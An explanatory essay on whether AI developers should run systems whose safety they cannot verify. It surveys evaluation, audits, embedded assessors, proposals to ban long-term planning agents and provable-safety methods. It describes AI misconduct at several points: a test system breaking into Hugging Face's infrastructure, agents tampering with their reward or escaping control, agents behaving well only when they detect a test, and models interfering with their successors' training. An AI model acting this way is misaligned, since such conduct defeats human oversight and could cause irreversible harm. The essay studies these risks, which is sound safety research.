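# Whether AI developers should run systems they cannot verify themselves

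## What it means to verify an AI system, and who does it

AI developers, the organisations that design and train AI systems, regularly have to decide whether to put a new model into use, and the people who decide cannot personally check everything the decision depends on. Suppose a developer asks one of its designers to decide whether to approve a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time). She worked on one stage of its training. Colleagues have tested whether the model gives useful help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the results look acceptable to her, but she did not run the tests and is not a biologist. She also knows that customers will use the model in ways nobody tested.

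What she should do depends a good deal on why she cannot check, which has to do with how developers make these models.

### How a model comes about

Programmers write the instructions in ordinary software, so if a program misbehaves, they can usually find the lines responsible. A frontier model has no such lines because its behaviour comes from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a neural network processes this data, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its nodes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people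 prefer and penalising others. Finally, the developer combines the model with other components, such as content filters and a chat interface, to make a system that people can use. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

People write the code for the network's general layout and training procedure, but that code could be identical for a model that behaves well and one that behaves badly. What the model does with a given input depends on its weights, which are numbers that no person chose. The developer has all of these numbers on file, but nobody has a general method for working out the model's behaviour from them without running the model and observing it.

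An engineer with the drawings for a bridge knows the dimensions of each beam and the strength of the steel, so she can calculate what load the bridge will carry before anyone builds it. If she later tests the bridge by driving a heavy lorry across, she can use the same calculation to work out what the result means for other lorries. Frontier AI models can also be tested, but the theory needed to apply the results to untested cases is mostly missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

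The contrast is a little too stark, since researchers in a field called interpretability do study how networks represent concepts internally. But according to *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, the field was still looking for techniques that work at scale and do better than studying inputs and outputs alone.

### What the terms mean

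Verifying a claim about an AI system means establishing that the system has a stated property, using evidence that others can inspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, gives the example of confirming a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Safety can be verified in this sense only once someone has written a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. *The Singapore Consensus* therefore distinguishes verification, which is checking that the system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification is the right one. For example, if a specification only forbids a chatbot from printing the names of certain chemicals, the chatbot could meet it and still explain in other words how to make a poison.

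Formal verification, the strictest kind, is a mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets a written specification. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by Max Tegmark of MIT, describes a process in which a person specifies what a piece of code must do, an AI system writes both the code and a proof that it complies, and a small program checks the proof. Machine checking of AI-written proofs already works in mathematics. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that anyone can download and check by machine in minutes. Those checks establish that the theorems are true, but nothing about the model that produced the proofs. *The Singapore Consensus* grants that formal verification gives a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but judges that, with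 current models and methods, it cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

In practice, developers mostly do evaluation, which means testing what a model can do or tends to do on chosen tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. This result measures the agent's ability, and finding out whether it would attack software without being asked requires a different test.

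In an audit, people who did not build a system examine the developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did something close to this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the reviewers a private version of its report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The review thus supported the developer's main conclusion but cast doubt on a narrower one, which is a reason to check which claims any audit covered.

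A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe enough to write code inside the company because it has no internet access and staff review every change before it takes effect. This argument depends on the stated use, so it would not support selling the model to the public.

So it matters whether the designer is approving training, internal deployment or external deployment. During training, the developer is still changing the weights, though it may already be running the model on realistic tasks. Internal deployment means that the company's own staff and systems use the model, before or without a public release, and external deployment means that customers or the public use it. Public debate tends to concentrate on release. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour,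 and its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, for example if a model inside the company tampers with the training of its successor. Taylor recounts how a system built on OpenAI's models, while being tested for hacking skills, broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it, but OpenAI took another five days to realise that its own test was the source. An approval procedure that began only at release would not have covered that test.

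### Who can see what

The people who train a model have the most direct view of it, because they work with its training data, source code and checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model). But the stages of development need different skills, and sometimes different companies carry them out, so someone who shaped the model's behavior in post-training may know little about what went into pre-training. Web-scale datasets are also too large for anyone to read through.

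Internal safety teams run the evaluations, usually with access to much of the same material, but they work for the developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer judges whether its own product is too risky to release while competing on speed and market share. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. They also warn of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves.

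Senior approvers, who are executives and sometimes board members, rank above these teams and have the authority to hold a model back. They mostly read what other people have written, and they rely on the safety team's summary much as the designer relies on her colleagues' test results. The people with the most power to stop a release will therefore often have the least first-hand knowledge of the model.

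Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research. Taylor compares this kind of testing to inspecting a semiconductor wafer at the end of the production line, which shows that the wafer has failed but not which step went wrong. In the autumn of 2026, the two largest American developers began to admit embedded assessors, outside checkers who work inside a company for a period with access to non-public models, data and staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR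 staff had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, each with its own task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine monitoring and alignment (whether a model's aims and conduct match what its developer intended), with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models through reward. Goodfire will analyse models during training. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI to investigate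 whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception.

Assessors who are given access can still lack information or time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and that it selects the staff the assessors may speak to. Three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in all, and faced so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents that nobody has fully verified. They rated the agents' judgement as significantly worse than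 that of human researchers.

Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. The institutes can have access to classified knowledge that companies lack, but they are limited by money, staff and access to the developers. Taylor, who helped set up the American effort in 2023 and now runs an AI company, says that its team should have worked inside and alongside the laboratories but lacked the funding and access to do so, and that this was still true in August 2026.

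Customers are last in the chain and see the least of the model. They have only the product's responses and what the developer chooses to publish, which Brundage and colleagues warn is often misleading. A hospital or bank knows better than anyone further up the chain how it intends to use the system. It can test the system on its own work, but it cannot examine how the developer trained the model or what the developer's internal evaluations found.

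### Three ways of being unable to check

When the designer says she cannot verify the model, she may mean that she cannot do it herself but someone else can. This is probably true, at least in part, of the question about biological weapons. She lacks the expertise, but SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has it, and Reuters reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If someone competent has the access and time to check, she has to decide whether to trust their findings, and for that she needs to know who did the checking, what they saw, and whether they were free to report bad news.

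Some checks are not yet possible for anyone, but may become so. Checking an AI system for hidden aims seems to be one of them. *The Singapore Consensus* observes that researchers cannot inspect a system's goals directly, and that its behaviour is only sometimes consistent with coherent principles. Apollo Research plans to study whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable at all, which suggests how unsettled the methods are. A better-qualified colleague cannot do the check for the designer, so she has to decide what to do in the meantime without knowing how long that will be.

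It may also be that nobody can do the check with a reasonable amount of money and effort. Some people go further and say that verification is mathematically impossible. *Design, Implement and Verify*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, appeals to Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and decide correctly, in every case, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. "Friendly to humans" would be such a property, so no procedure can correctly sort all possible AI systems into friendly and unfriendly ones. The essay concedes that this seems to prove too much, since people do write reliable software. They do it by working out why a program is correct as they write it. The essay concludes that nobody can verify an arbitrarily complex, opaque system after it is built.

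A commenter's replies beneath the essay greatly weaken the argument from the theorem, but not the practical worry. "Adds two numbers" is also a property that no algorithm can decide for all programs, yet people build calculators, because they need only one program that works, not a way to classify every program. The theorem does not rule out a verifier that may sometimes answer "don't know". And it concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. It does not apply to programs that fit in the physical universe, because somebody could in principle examine every state that such a program can reach.

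The replies seem right about the mathematics, but their last step shows only that verification is possible in principle. Take a model that accepts prompts of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible prompts is 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,699. No theorem rules out testing them all, but nobody ever will. Any practical method has to use some structure in the network that lets one check cover a great many cases, and it is an open question whether such structure exists for the properties that matter. Expense is also an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues, who grade audits by how much assurance they provide, expect higher grades to cost more and consider the two highest not yet feasible.

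A single model will usually present all three problems, for different properties. The designer can have a specialist check the biology, has no good method for detecting hidden aims, and could never test every prompt. People also disagree about which problem applies to a given property. Someone who expects a method for detecting hidden aims within two years will probably give her different advice from someone who thinks there will never be one.

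People hold four broad views on what she and her employer should do. The most restrictive is that a developer should not run a system whose safety it cannot verify. Another is that developers should build only systems they can prove safe. A third, closer to ordinary engineering practice, is that the designer may rely on checks by other people, as long as those people are competent and see enough. The fourth is to permit limited use on limited evidence and expand that use as the evidence improves.

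## The view that unverified systems should not be run

People who say that developers should not run systems they cannot verify are mostly worried about systems that could stop anyone from fixing them, not about systems like spam filters, which somebody can fix after some email disappears. They would forbid developers even to build some of the systems they worry about.

### Agents that nobody can test safely

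The computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield published the best-known version of the argument in the journal *Science* in April 2024. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, quotes their main proposal, which is to forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and to control the resources needed to build them. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to do more for a given goal over a long period, a definition Cohen discussed in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy.

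The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A long-term planning agent that is able to escape human control would probably have a reason to do so, because people could otherwise switch it off or get in the way of its goal.
2. To find out whether it would escape, a tester has to give it either a real opportunity or a fake one.
3. If the opportunity is real, the agent may take it, and the tester may have no way to undo the result.
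4. If the opportunity is fake, a capable enough agent may notice this and behave well, since developers release only the agents that pass.
5. Nobody has another method, such as a good theory of how these agents behave, for showing that an agent would turn down a real opportunity.
6. The harm could be permanent and could include human extinction, so a developer needs grounds for confidence before building the agent.

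If all of this is right, developers should not build such agents yet. Cohen adds that governments should relax the rules once the science improves.

The claim that the agent would have a reason to escape needs the most support, and Cohen had defended it in an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. Suppose an agent runs a warehouse, and every evening a manager types in a score out of ten, which the agent's training pushes it to maximise. After a year, the agent's experience fits two hypotheses, that its reward depends on how well the warehouse runs or that it depends on whatever number reaches the computer. The two have always matched, but the agent could find out which one matters by tampering with the computer, and a good reasoner would try this if it had little downside. If the number is what counts, the agent can keep it at ten, and its only remaining problem is that somebody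 might change it back. Cohen argues that the probability of this never quite reaches zero, so the agent could always use more energy and control to reduce it further.

Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, lists six assumptions behind this argument, including that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses, that it does not rule out in advance that tampering would be worthwhile, and that a successful takeover is possible. Cohen does not claim that every agent fits this description, and he has designed one that does not. In his "boxed myopic" proposal, the agent talks to one person in a sealed room and picks its actions only for the reward it will receive during the current episode. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode and only then opens the door. The agent's words can affect the outside world only after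 it has no more reward to gain from the episode, so taking over the world would not help it. Cohen thinks that people could build this, though a sealed room would be inconvenient for many business uses. His worry is therefore about very capable agents that plan far ahead, and capable agents that do not plan far ahead may be much safer.

The dilemma about testing seems right for an agent that can reliably tell a fake opportunity from a real one, but it does not make all testing useless. An agent that tries to escape from a fake environment has shown that it is dangerous. How much a pass should reassure the developer depends on how often dangerous agents fail the test. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent would escape if it could, and the test never fails a harmless agent. If the test catches 80% of dangerous agents, a pass lowers the chance to about 2%.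 If it catches only 10%, because most recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. Cohen worries that the developer will not know when it has moved from the first situation to the second. He thinks that even hundreds of papers showing that a test works on the most advanced agents of the day would not show that it works on agents that recognise it.

### Which systems the ban would cover

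If tests cannot be trusted, regulators need another way to decide which agents are too capable. In Cohen's account, they would list the capabilities that would let an agent escape human control and take over infrastructure, then estimate what resources and kind of training could produce them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the *Science* paper as treating a system as "dangerously capable" if its training used enough resources that it might have those capabilities. The ban would apply before the agent was built, so regulators would not need to test the finished agent.

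The obvious measure of resources is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen called this a crude proxy and was vague about where the line should go, suggesting ten to the power of "20 something" and then perhaps "30 something". A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. Osogami applies it to Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, giving about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That exceeds 10^25, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and imposes extra duties on its developer. A line at 10^30 would be about 27,000 times Llama's figure.

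Cohen would exempt everything below the line, as well as systems of any size that purely imitate people. He argues that a perfect imitation of a person writing an essay is no better at pursuing a goal than that person. In 2024 he described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose ability came from imitating human text. By that description, the ban would not have covered the models of the time.

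The description is now less accurate, though. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an online essay, argues that pure language models are relatively safe and that open-ended reinforcement learning makes unintended capabilities much more likely. Reinforcement learning is now important enough in frontier training that METR's assignment at OpenAI centres on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. By Cohen's classification, then, frontier models have moved towards the forbidden class, but they would belong in it only if they could also escape human control and keep what they had taken. The system that broke into Hugging Face during a test escaped its developer's containment, but Hugging Face was able to stop it. A designer who accepts the argument could still approve today's model, but would have more trouble approving the next, much larger training run.

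It is also hard to know where to set a capability limit without building a system that exceeds it. Regulators would have to extrapolate from weaker systems, which Cohen and his co-authors refuse to do when judging whether an agent is safe. The two positions are compatible, though, because regulators can deliberately set the limit too low. Cohen accepts that this would stop some harmless systems, and he is not optimistic about setting the limit precisely.

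A low limit on training compute can still miss dangerous systems. Osogami points out that agents now get much of their reasoning ability from computation during use, for example by searching through many possible plans. Several copies can search in parallel, and an agent can store its results for another to use later. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends that regulators update such thresholds and combine them with other measures. LessWrong users discussing *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also disagreed about whether training determines if a model is an agent, or whether a user can turn it into one later with surrounding software or even a clever enough prompt. If users can do this, a rule about what the developer designed will miss some agents.

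Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human. In the simplest version, people may allow T consecutive actions once they know that T − 1 actions carry very low risk. A regulator can count actions much more easily than it can observe everything an agent does to the world. But if people learn that T − 1 actions are safe by running the agent, they are again running a system they have not verified. Osogami warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a set date, in which case it would pass every stage before then.

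The proposal in *Science* forbids building such systems, so the designer would have to object at the start of training, well before release. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives practical reasons for acting this early. A dangerous model that is never released still exists on its developer's computers, where somebody may steal it or release it by accident. Meta's LLaMA model got out unintentionally, and removing a model's safety training can cost as little as $200. Cohen's premises provide a further reason, because training by reward involves running the agent. If it becomes capable enough during training, it may get its real opportunity before the tests begin.

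If developers do not run unverified systems, researchers cannot experiment on the ones they would most like to study. Cohen has answered a similar complaint about restrictions on open models by comparing the models to pathogens, which scientists should study in a laboratory and not release into the wild. That is a good answer for models that a laboratory can contain, but if an agent could escape, researchers would have to rely on theory and weaker systems and hope that what they learned still applied.

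### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this hope is badly misplaced. In his 2023 article for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he argued that engineers normally learn from their mistakes, but nobody would survive to learn from a failure with superhuman AI. He noted that it took more than 60 years to go from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and thought that making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it does not kill literally everyone, could take at least half as long. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts the claim to superintelligence that someone builds with "anything remotely like current techniques". Like Cohen, Yudkowsky is arguing about a class of future systems.

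Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, shows that having only one attempt at something does not by itself make it dangerous. Someone who drinks deadly poison from a water bottle cannot learn from the mistake, but this is no reason to stop drinking water, because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in lower-stakes situations that resemble the real one closely enough. The argument from having only one attempt therefore also needs the claims that failure is reasonably likely and that practice on weaker systems will not teach us enough.

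Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026 with *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Much of the discussion below the post was about whether his critics had misread him. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier accused him of moving from "you have to get it right on the first critical try" to "you can't learn anything from experiments before then". Defenders replied that the issue was always whether people would learn *enough*. One compared the critics to somebody who is asked "will we sell enough paintings to cover the rent?" and answers that selling paintings brings in money. This reply seems fair, but it leaves open how much people will learn, and another participant complained that the post did nothing to settle that.

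The historical examples in the discussion support different conclusions. The Mars Observer spacecraft failed after vapour had built up for eleven months without any sensor detecting it, and no engineer could go and repair it. France could not try again after the Maginot Line failed, but Germany also had only one attempt, and it succeeded. A commenter reported that at least two people had calculated beforehand how the Chernobyl reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did. The manuals forbade operators to get close to those conditions, but the control room did not display the value they needed to watch. If that account is right, the reactor exploded even though the theory behind it was much better than the theory behind any frontier model.

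People disagree most about how much an AI system changes once it could take over. In an exchange under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one commenter argued that a system that cannot take over mostly has no incentive to try, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how one that could take over would behave. The commenter admitted having little beyond intuition to offer someone who disagreed. There is not much direct evidence, since nobody has observed a system that could take over.

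Carlsmith also asks whether people could avoid ever facing the critical attempt, which arises when an AI agent becomes able to take over if it chooses to. Whether an agent can take over depends on everyone else's strength as well as its own, so with good enough defences, and power spread widely enough, perhaps no single agent ever could. Cohen similarly remarks in his interview that people might create a world in which escaping control takes more intelligence. But Carlsmith thinks that defending against very capable AI agents may require other very capable AI agents, and that all of them together might then be able to take over if they coordinated. He thinks some group of agents will probably be able to do so eventually if development continues unabated, though he leaves open how hard it would be to ensure that they didn't.

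### Safety claims without a standard

In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, Manheim (2023) argues that a developer who releases a model without a safety standard, verification that the model meets it, and clear limits on use has released an unsafe model. The argument applies to the models people use today. Engineers rate a metal rod for a given load, duration and temperature range, and the rod fails if it bends too far under those conditions. Language models have no comparable specification. Testers look for known kinds of failure, but Manheim concludes that checking such a model for safety is meaningless because there is no agreed standard for which results would make it unfit for a given use, or for where it should never be used.

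Several readers objected that this confuses safety with knowledge of safety. Writing a standard for a rod does not make the rod stronger, and people can talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe without a standard for bears. Another reader thought that tests are informative even without a standard. If skilled testers tried to make GPT-4 do dangerous things and failed, that is some evidence that it is hard to make it do them.

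Manheim conceded in reply that some things are safe despite our ignorance, and that even a vague description of what could go wrong would improve on the status quo. He also called adversarial testing a great idea. He offered a clumsier but more accurate title, which said in effect that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect unless they can say what being unsafe in that respect would mean. He still objected that many people in machine learning call a system safe when they only mean that nobody has convinced them it will hurt anyone.

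The weaker claim is much easier to defend, and the designer can act on it by asking her colleagues what test result would have been unacceptable and whether anyone wrote it down before running the tests. If nobody did, she does not really know what the model has passed. This shows that the developer should not tell customers that the model is safe, a smaller demand than Cohen's or Yudkowsky's. It does not show that she should refuse to run the model.

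### Who has to prove what

Supporters of a ban put the burden of proof on the developer. They argue that regulators should be able to stop a project without first showing that the agent would escape, because the escape itself might be the first evidence. Cohen says that governments cannot wait to regulate until somebody has found a safe way to build these agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) bases this position on the precautionary principle, which it takes to mean proceeding with caution when a risk is extremely severe and its likelihood unknown. The paper notes that scientists have applied the principle to research on dangerous pathogens and to geoengineering, and it cites surveys in which many machine-learning researchers gave catastrophic outcomes from superintelligence a probability above 10%.

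An unknown likelihood of disaster is not enough by itself to reverse the burden of proof. Carlsmith imagines running a small experiment near a supervolcano for the first time. If it set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody would learn from the mistake, but it would still be reasonable to go ahead if the existing evidence made an eruption extremely unlikely. The developer owes an unusual amount of proof only if there is some positive reason to expect trouble, and here that reason is mainly Cohen's argument about incentives. If that argument fails, so does much of the case for reversing the burden.

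A critique in Lawfare argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have not proved their thesis because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. It is reasonable to stop there if advocates of a ban must prove their case, but if developers must prove safety, the same open questions are a reason not to build. Neither side can therefore settle the dispute by pointing out that the other has not proved its claim. Competition between developers makes the dispute harder to settle, because one developer's caution does not bind the rest.

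The burden is also hard to meet, because nobody has said what would be enough. Cohen asks for confidence that an agent would be safe, and in 2024 he said that the field had no roadmap for getting there. Without an agreed test for lifting it, a temporary ban could last a very long time. However, Yudkowsky sets a low bar for "safe", so it would be unfair to call this a demand for certainty.

Since 2024, Bengio and Cohen have worked more on alternatives. Their 2025 paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but does not pursue goals in it. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if that probability was too high. Bengio and colleagues recommend this as a pragmatic measure if society builds highly capable agents despite the risks, which noticeably softens the flat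 prohibition in *Science*. They also discuss reducing risk by keeping agents narrow, limiting what they can do, or having them plan only a short way ahead. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, says in its profile *Michael Cohen* that his research is now mostly on finding agent designs that break the assumptions of his argument, "with some success".

The guardrail would itself be a powerful AI system, and somebody would have to check that it had no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues suggest, for instance, having it make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist, so that it could gain nothing by distorting its answers. They also argue that its training objective has a single best solution, and that more computing power would bring the system closer to it. If they are right, the guardrail would become more trustworthy as it became more capable, whereas they think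 current systems tend to become less trustworthy.

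## The view that developers should build only what can be proved safe

Bengio and Cohen's guardrail would estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and people would have to trust the estimate. Some researchers want a mathematical proof of safety instead, and most of them think a developer can get one only by planning for it from the start.

### Designing for proof

The LessWrong essay that appeals to Rice's theorem argues that programmers can verify a program as they write it, but not a finished, opaque system. A reader objected that researchers have taken apart plenty of malware that hackers wrote. That is true, but finding out what a piece of malware does is easier than showing that a program will never do something, and most safety claims are about what a system will never do.

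Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, turn this advice into a research programme. They want developers to deploy "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. A computer would check the proof before running the software, and the most powerful hardware would not run anything without one. They expect the deployed software will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would do the learning. An AI system would then write what it had learned as ordinary code, or researchers would use interpretability tools to extract the code from the trained network.

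Tegmark and Omohundro expect little loss of performance, since they think the advantage of neural networks lies in learning rather than execution. They are less confident about converting what a network has learned into code. An AI system that could convert all of its own knowledge might have to be about as capable as the systems they want to make safe, in which case the method would arrive too late.

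Proponents of this view also argue that only proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable enough adversary may find. However, a proof can exist but be far too long for anyone to find, so a developer who fails to find one cannot conclude that the system is unsafe.

### World model, specification and verifier

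*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader proposal for proof. Bengio and Russell, who helped write the proposal for a ban, also contributed to this paper, as did Tegmark and Omohundro. It describes a family of approaches with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Without a world model, a developer can only prove things about inputs and outputs, such as that a program never prints a certain word, but people usually care about the effects of those outputs.

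The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Where neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of that limit, provided the estimate becomes reliable as the verifier gets more computing time. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and a proof short enough for people to read is at level 10. In their view, only verifiers at level 8 or above give strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier can at least show how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

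Suppose, for example, that a neural network controls the inlet valve of a town's water tank, and nobody understands how the network makes its decisions. Once a minute, it decides whether the valve will be open or shut for the next minute. The specification requires the water level to stay between 20 and 180 cm. According to the world model, an open valve adds 8 cm a minute, a shut valve adds nothing, and the town draws between 0 and 5 cm a minute. The level therefore rises by 3 to 8 cm a minute with the valve open and falls by 0 to 5 cm a minute with it shut.

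The developer adds a short program that can overrule the network. It shuts the valve if the level is above 172 cm, opens it if the level is below 25 cm, and otherwise does what the network wants. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose the level is within its limits at the start of a minute.
2. If the valve is open, the level was at most 172 cm, so it rises to at most 180 cm.
3. If the valve is shut, the level was at least 25 cm, so it falls to no less than 20 cm.
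4. Either way, the level is still within its limits when the next minute starts, and the same reasoning applies again.

A tank that starts within its limits therefore always stays within them, whatever the network does. The proof would hold even if the network's outputs were aimed at flooding the town. So Dalrymple and colleagues do not require anyone to understand the AI system, as long as the verifier can check its outputs, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro expect to replace the network in most deployed software.

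Each part depends on assumptions that the proof does not establish. The world model assumes that the level sensor is accurate and that the town never draws more than 5 cm a minute. If a main bursts and the outflow reaches 12 cm a minute, the tank will run dry with the valve open, even though the proof is still valid. The specification assumes that only the water level matters. The network could meet it and still keep the tank nearly empty all summer, leaving too little water to fight a fire, or wear out the valve by switching it every minute. Relying on the verifier assumes that it has no errors and that the program it checked is the one that runs on the controller.

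Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system with a valid proof stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million for each minute of the tank's operation, the system stays safe with probability at least 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year. To guarantee 99.9% for a year, the developer would need an ε of about two in a billion. These probabilities are lower bounds, since an error in the model need not cause a flood. But the proof does not supply ε, so the method still depends on someone estimating it from experience of pumps, pipes and towns.

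### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program can check a proof by reading through it once, but finding one requires a search among all the strings that might be proofs, and their number grows exponentially with length. With only two symbols, there are about 10^30 strings of length 100. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the search becomes much easier if the proof can be split into smaller ones. Two searches for strings of length 50 cover about 2 × 10^15 strings in total. That is still a huge number. By contrast, the proof checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, has 300 lines, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

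Until recently, experts did most of the searching for proofs by hand. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. For most software, bugs were expected to cost less than proving that there were none, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, C. A. R. Hoare, who in 1969 had set out the vision of proving programs correct, wrote in 1995 that the world did not suffer much from the problem his research was meant to solve.

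Kleppmann expects AI to change this calculation by making proofs much cheaper. It could also change who does the work. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave people responsible for only the specification and the proof checker, though AI could help people notice what a specification leaves out. The designer who has to approve such a system would not need to understand the proof or know whether its author was competent or honest, because a correct checker rejects a bad proof from anyone. She would still need to understand the specification and the world model, because the checker cannot establish whether those are right.

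The rule against building what cannot be proved safe does not quite apply to the AI system that finds the proofs, because someone has to run that system before the proofs exist. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest keeping it well below human-level general ability and training it only on mathematics and computer science. It would interact only with a theorem prover and could only add proven facts to a library. Confining an unverified system this way seems much safer than giving an agent access to the internet, but it does not prove that the system is safe.

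### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis famously opposed the idea of proving programs correct long before anyone applied it to AI safety. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that a proof does little by itself to make mathematicians believe a theorem. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. Mathematicians come to trust a result by explaining it to each other, restating it, generalising it and using it in other proofs, which helps them find mistakes.

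De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs go unread because they are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns some hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer has to take the proof on faith. They also worried that people who believe a system cannot fail will remove its safeguards, so that any failure is massive, and they called this the Titanic effect. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had already decided not to provide specially for errors during operation, because verified programs should not have any.

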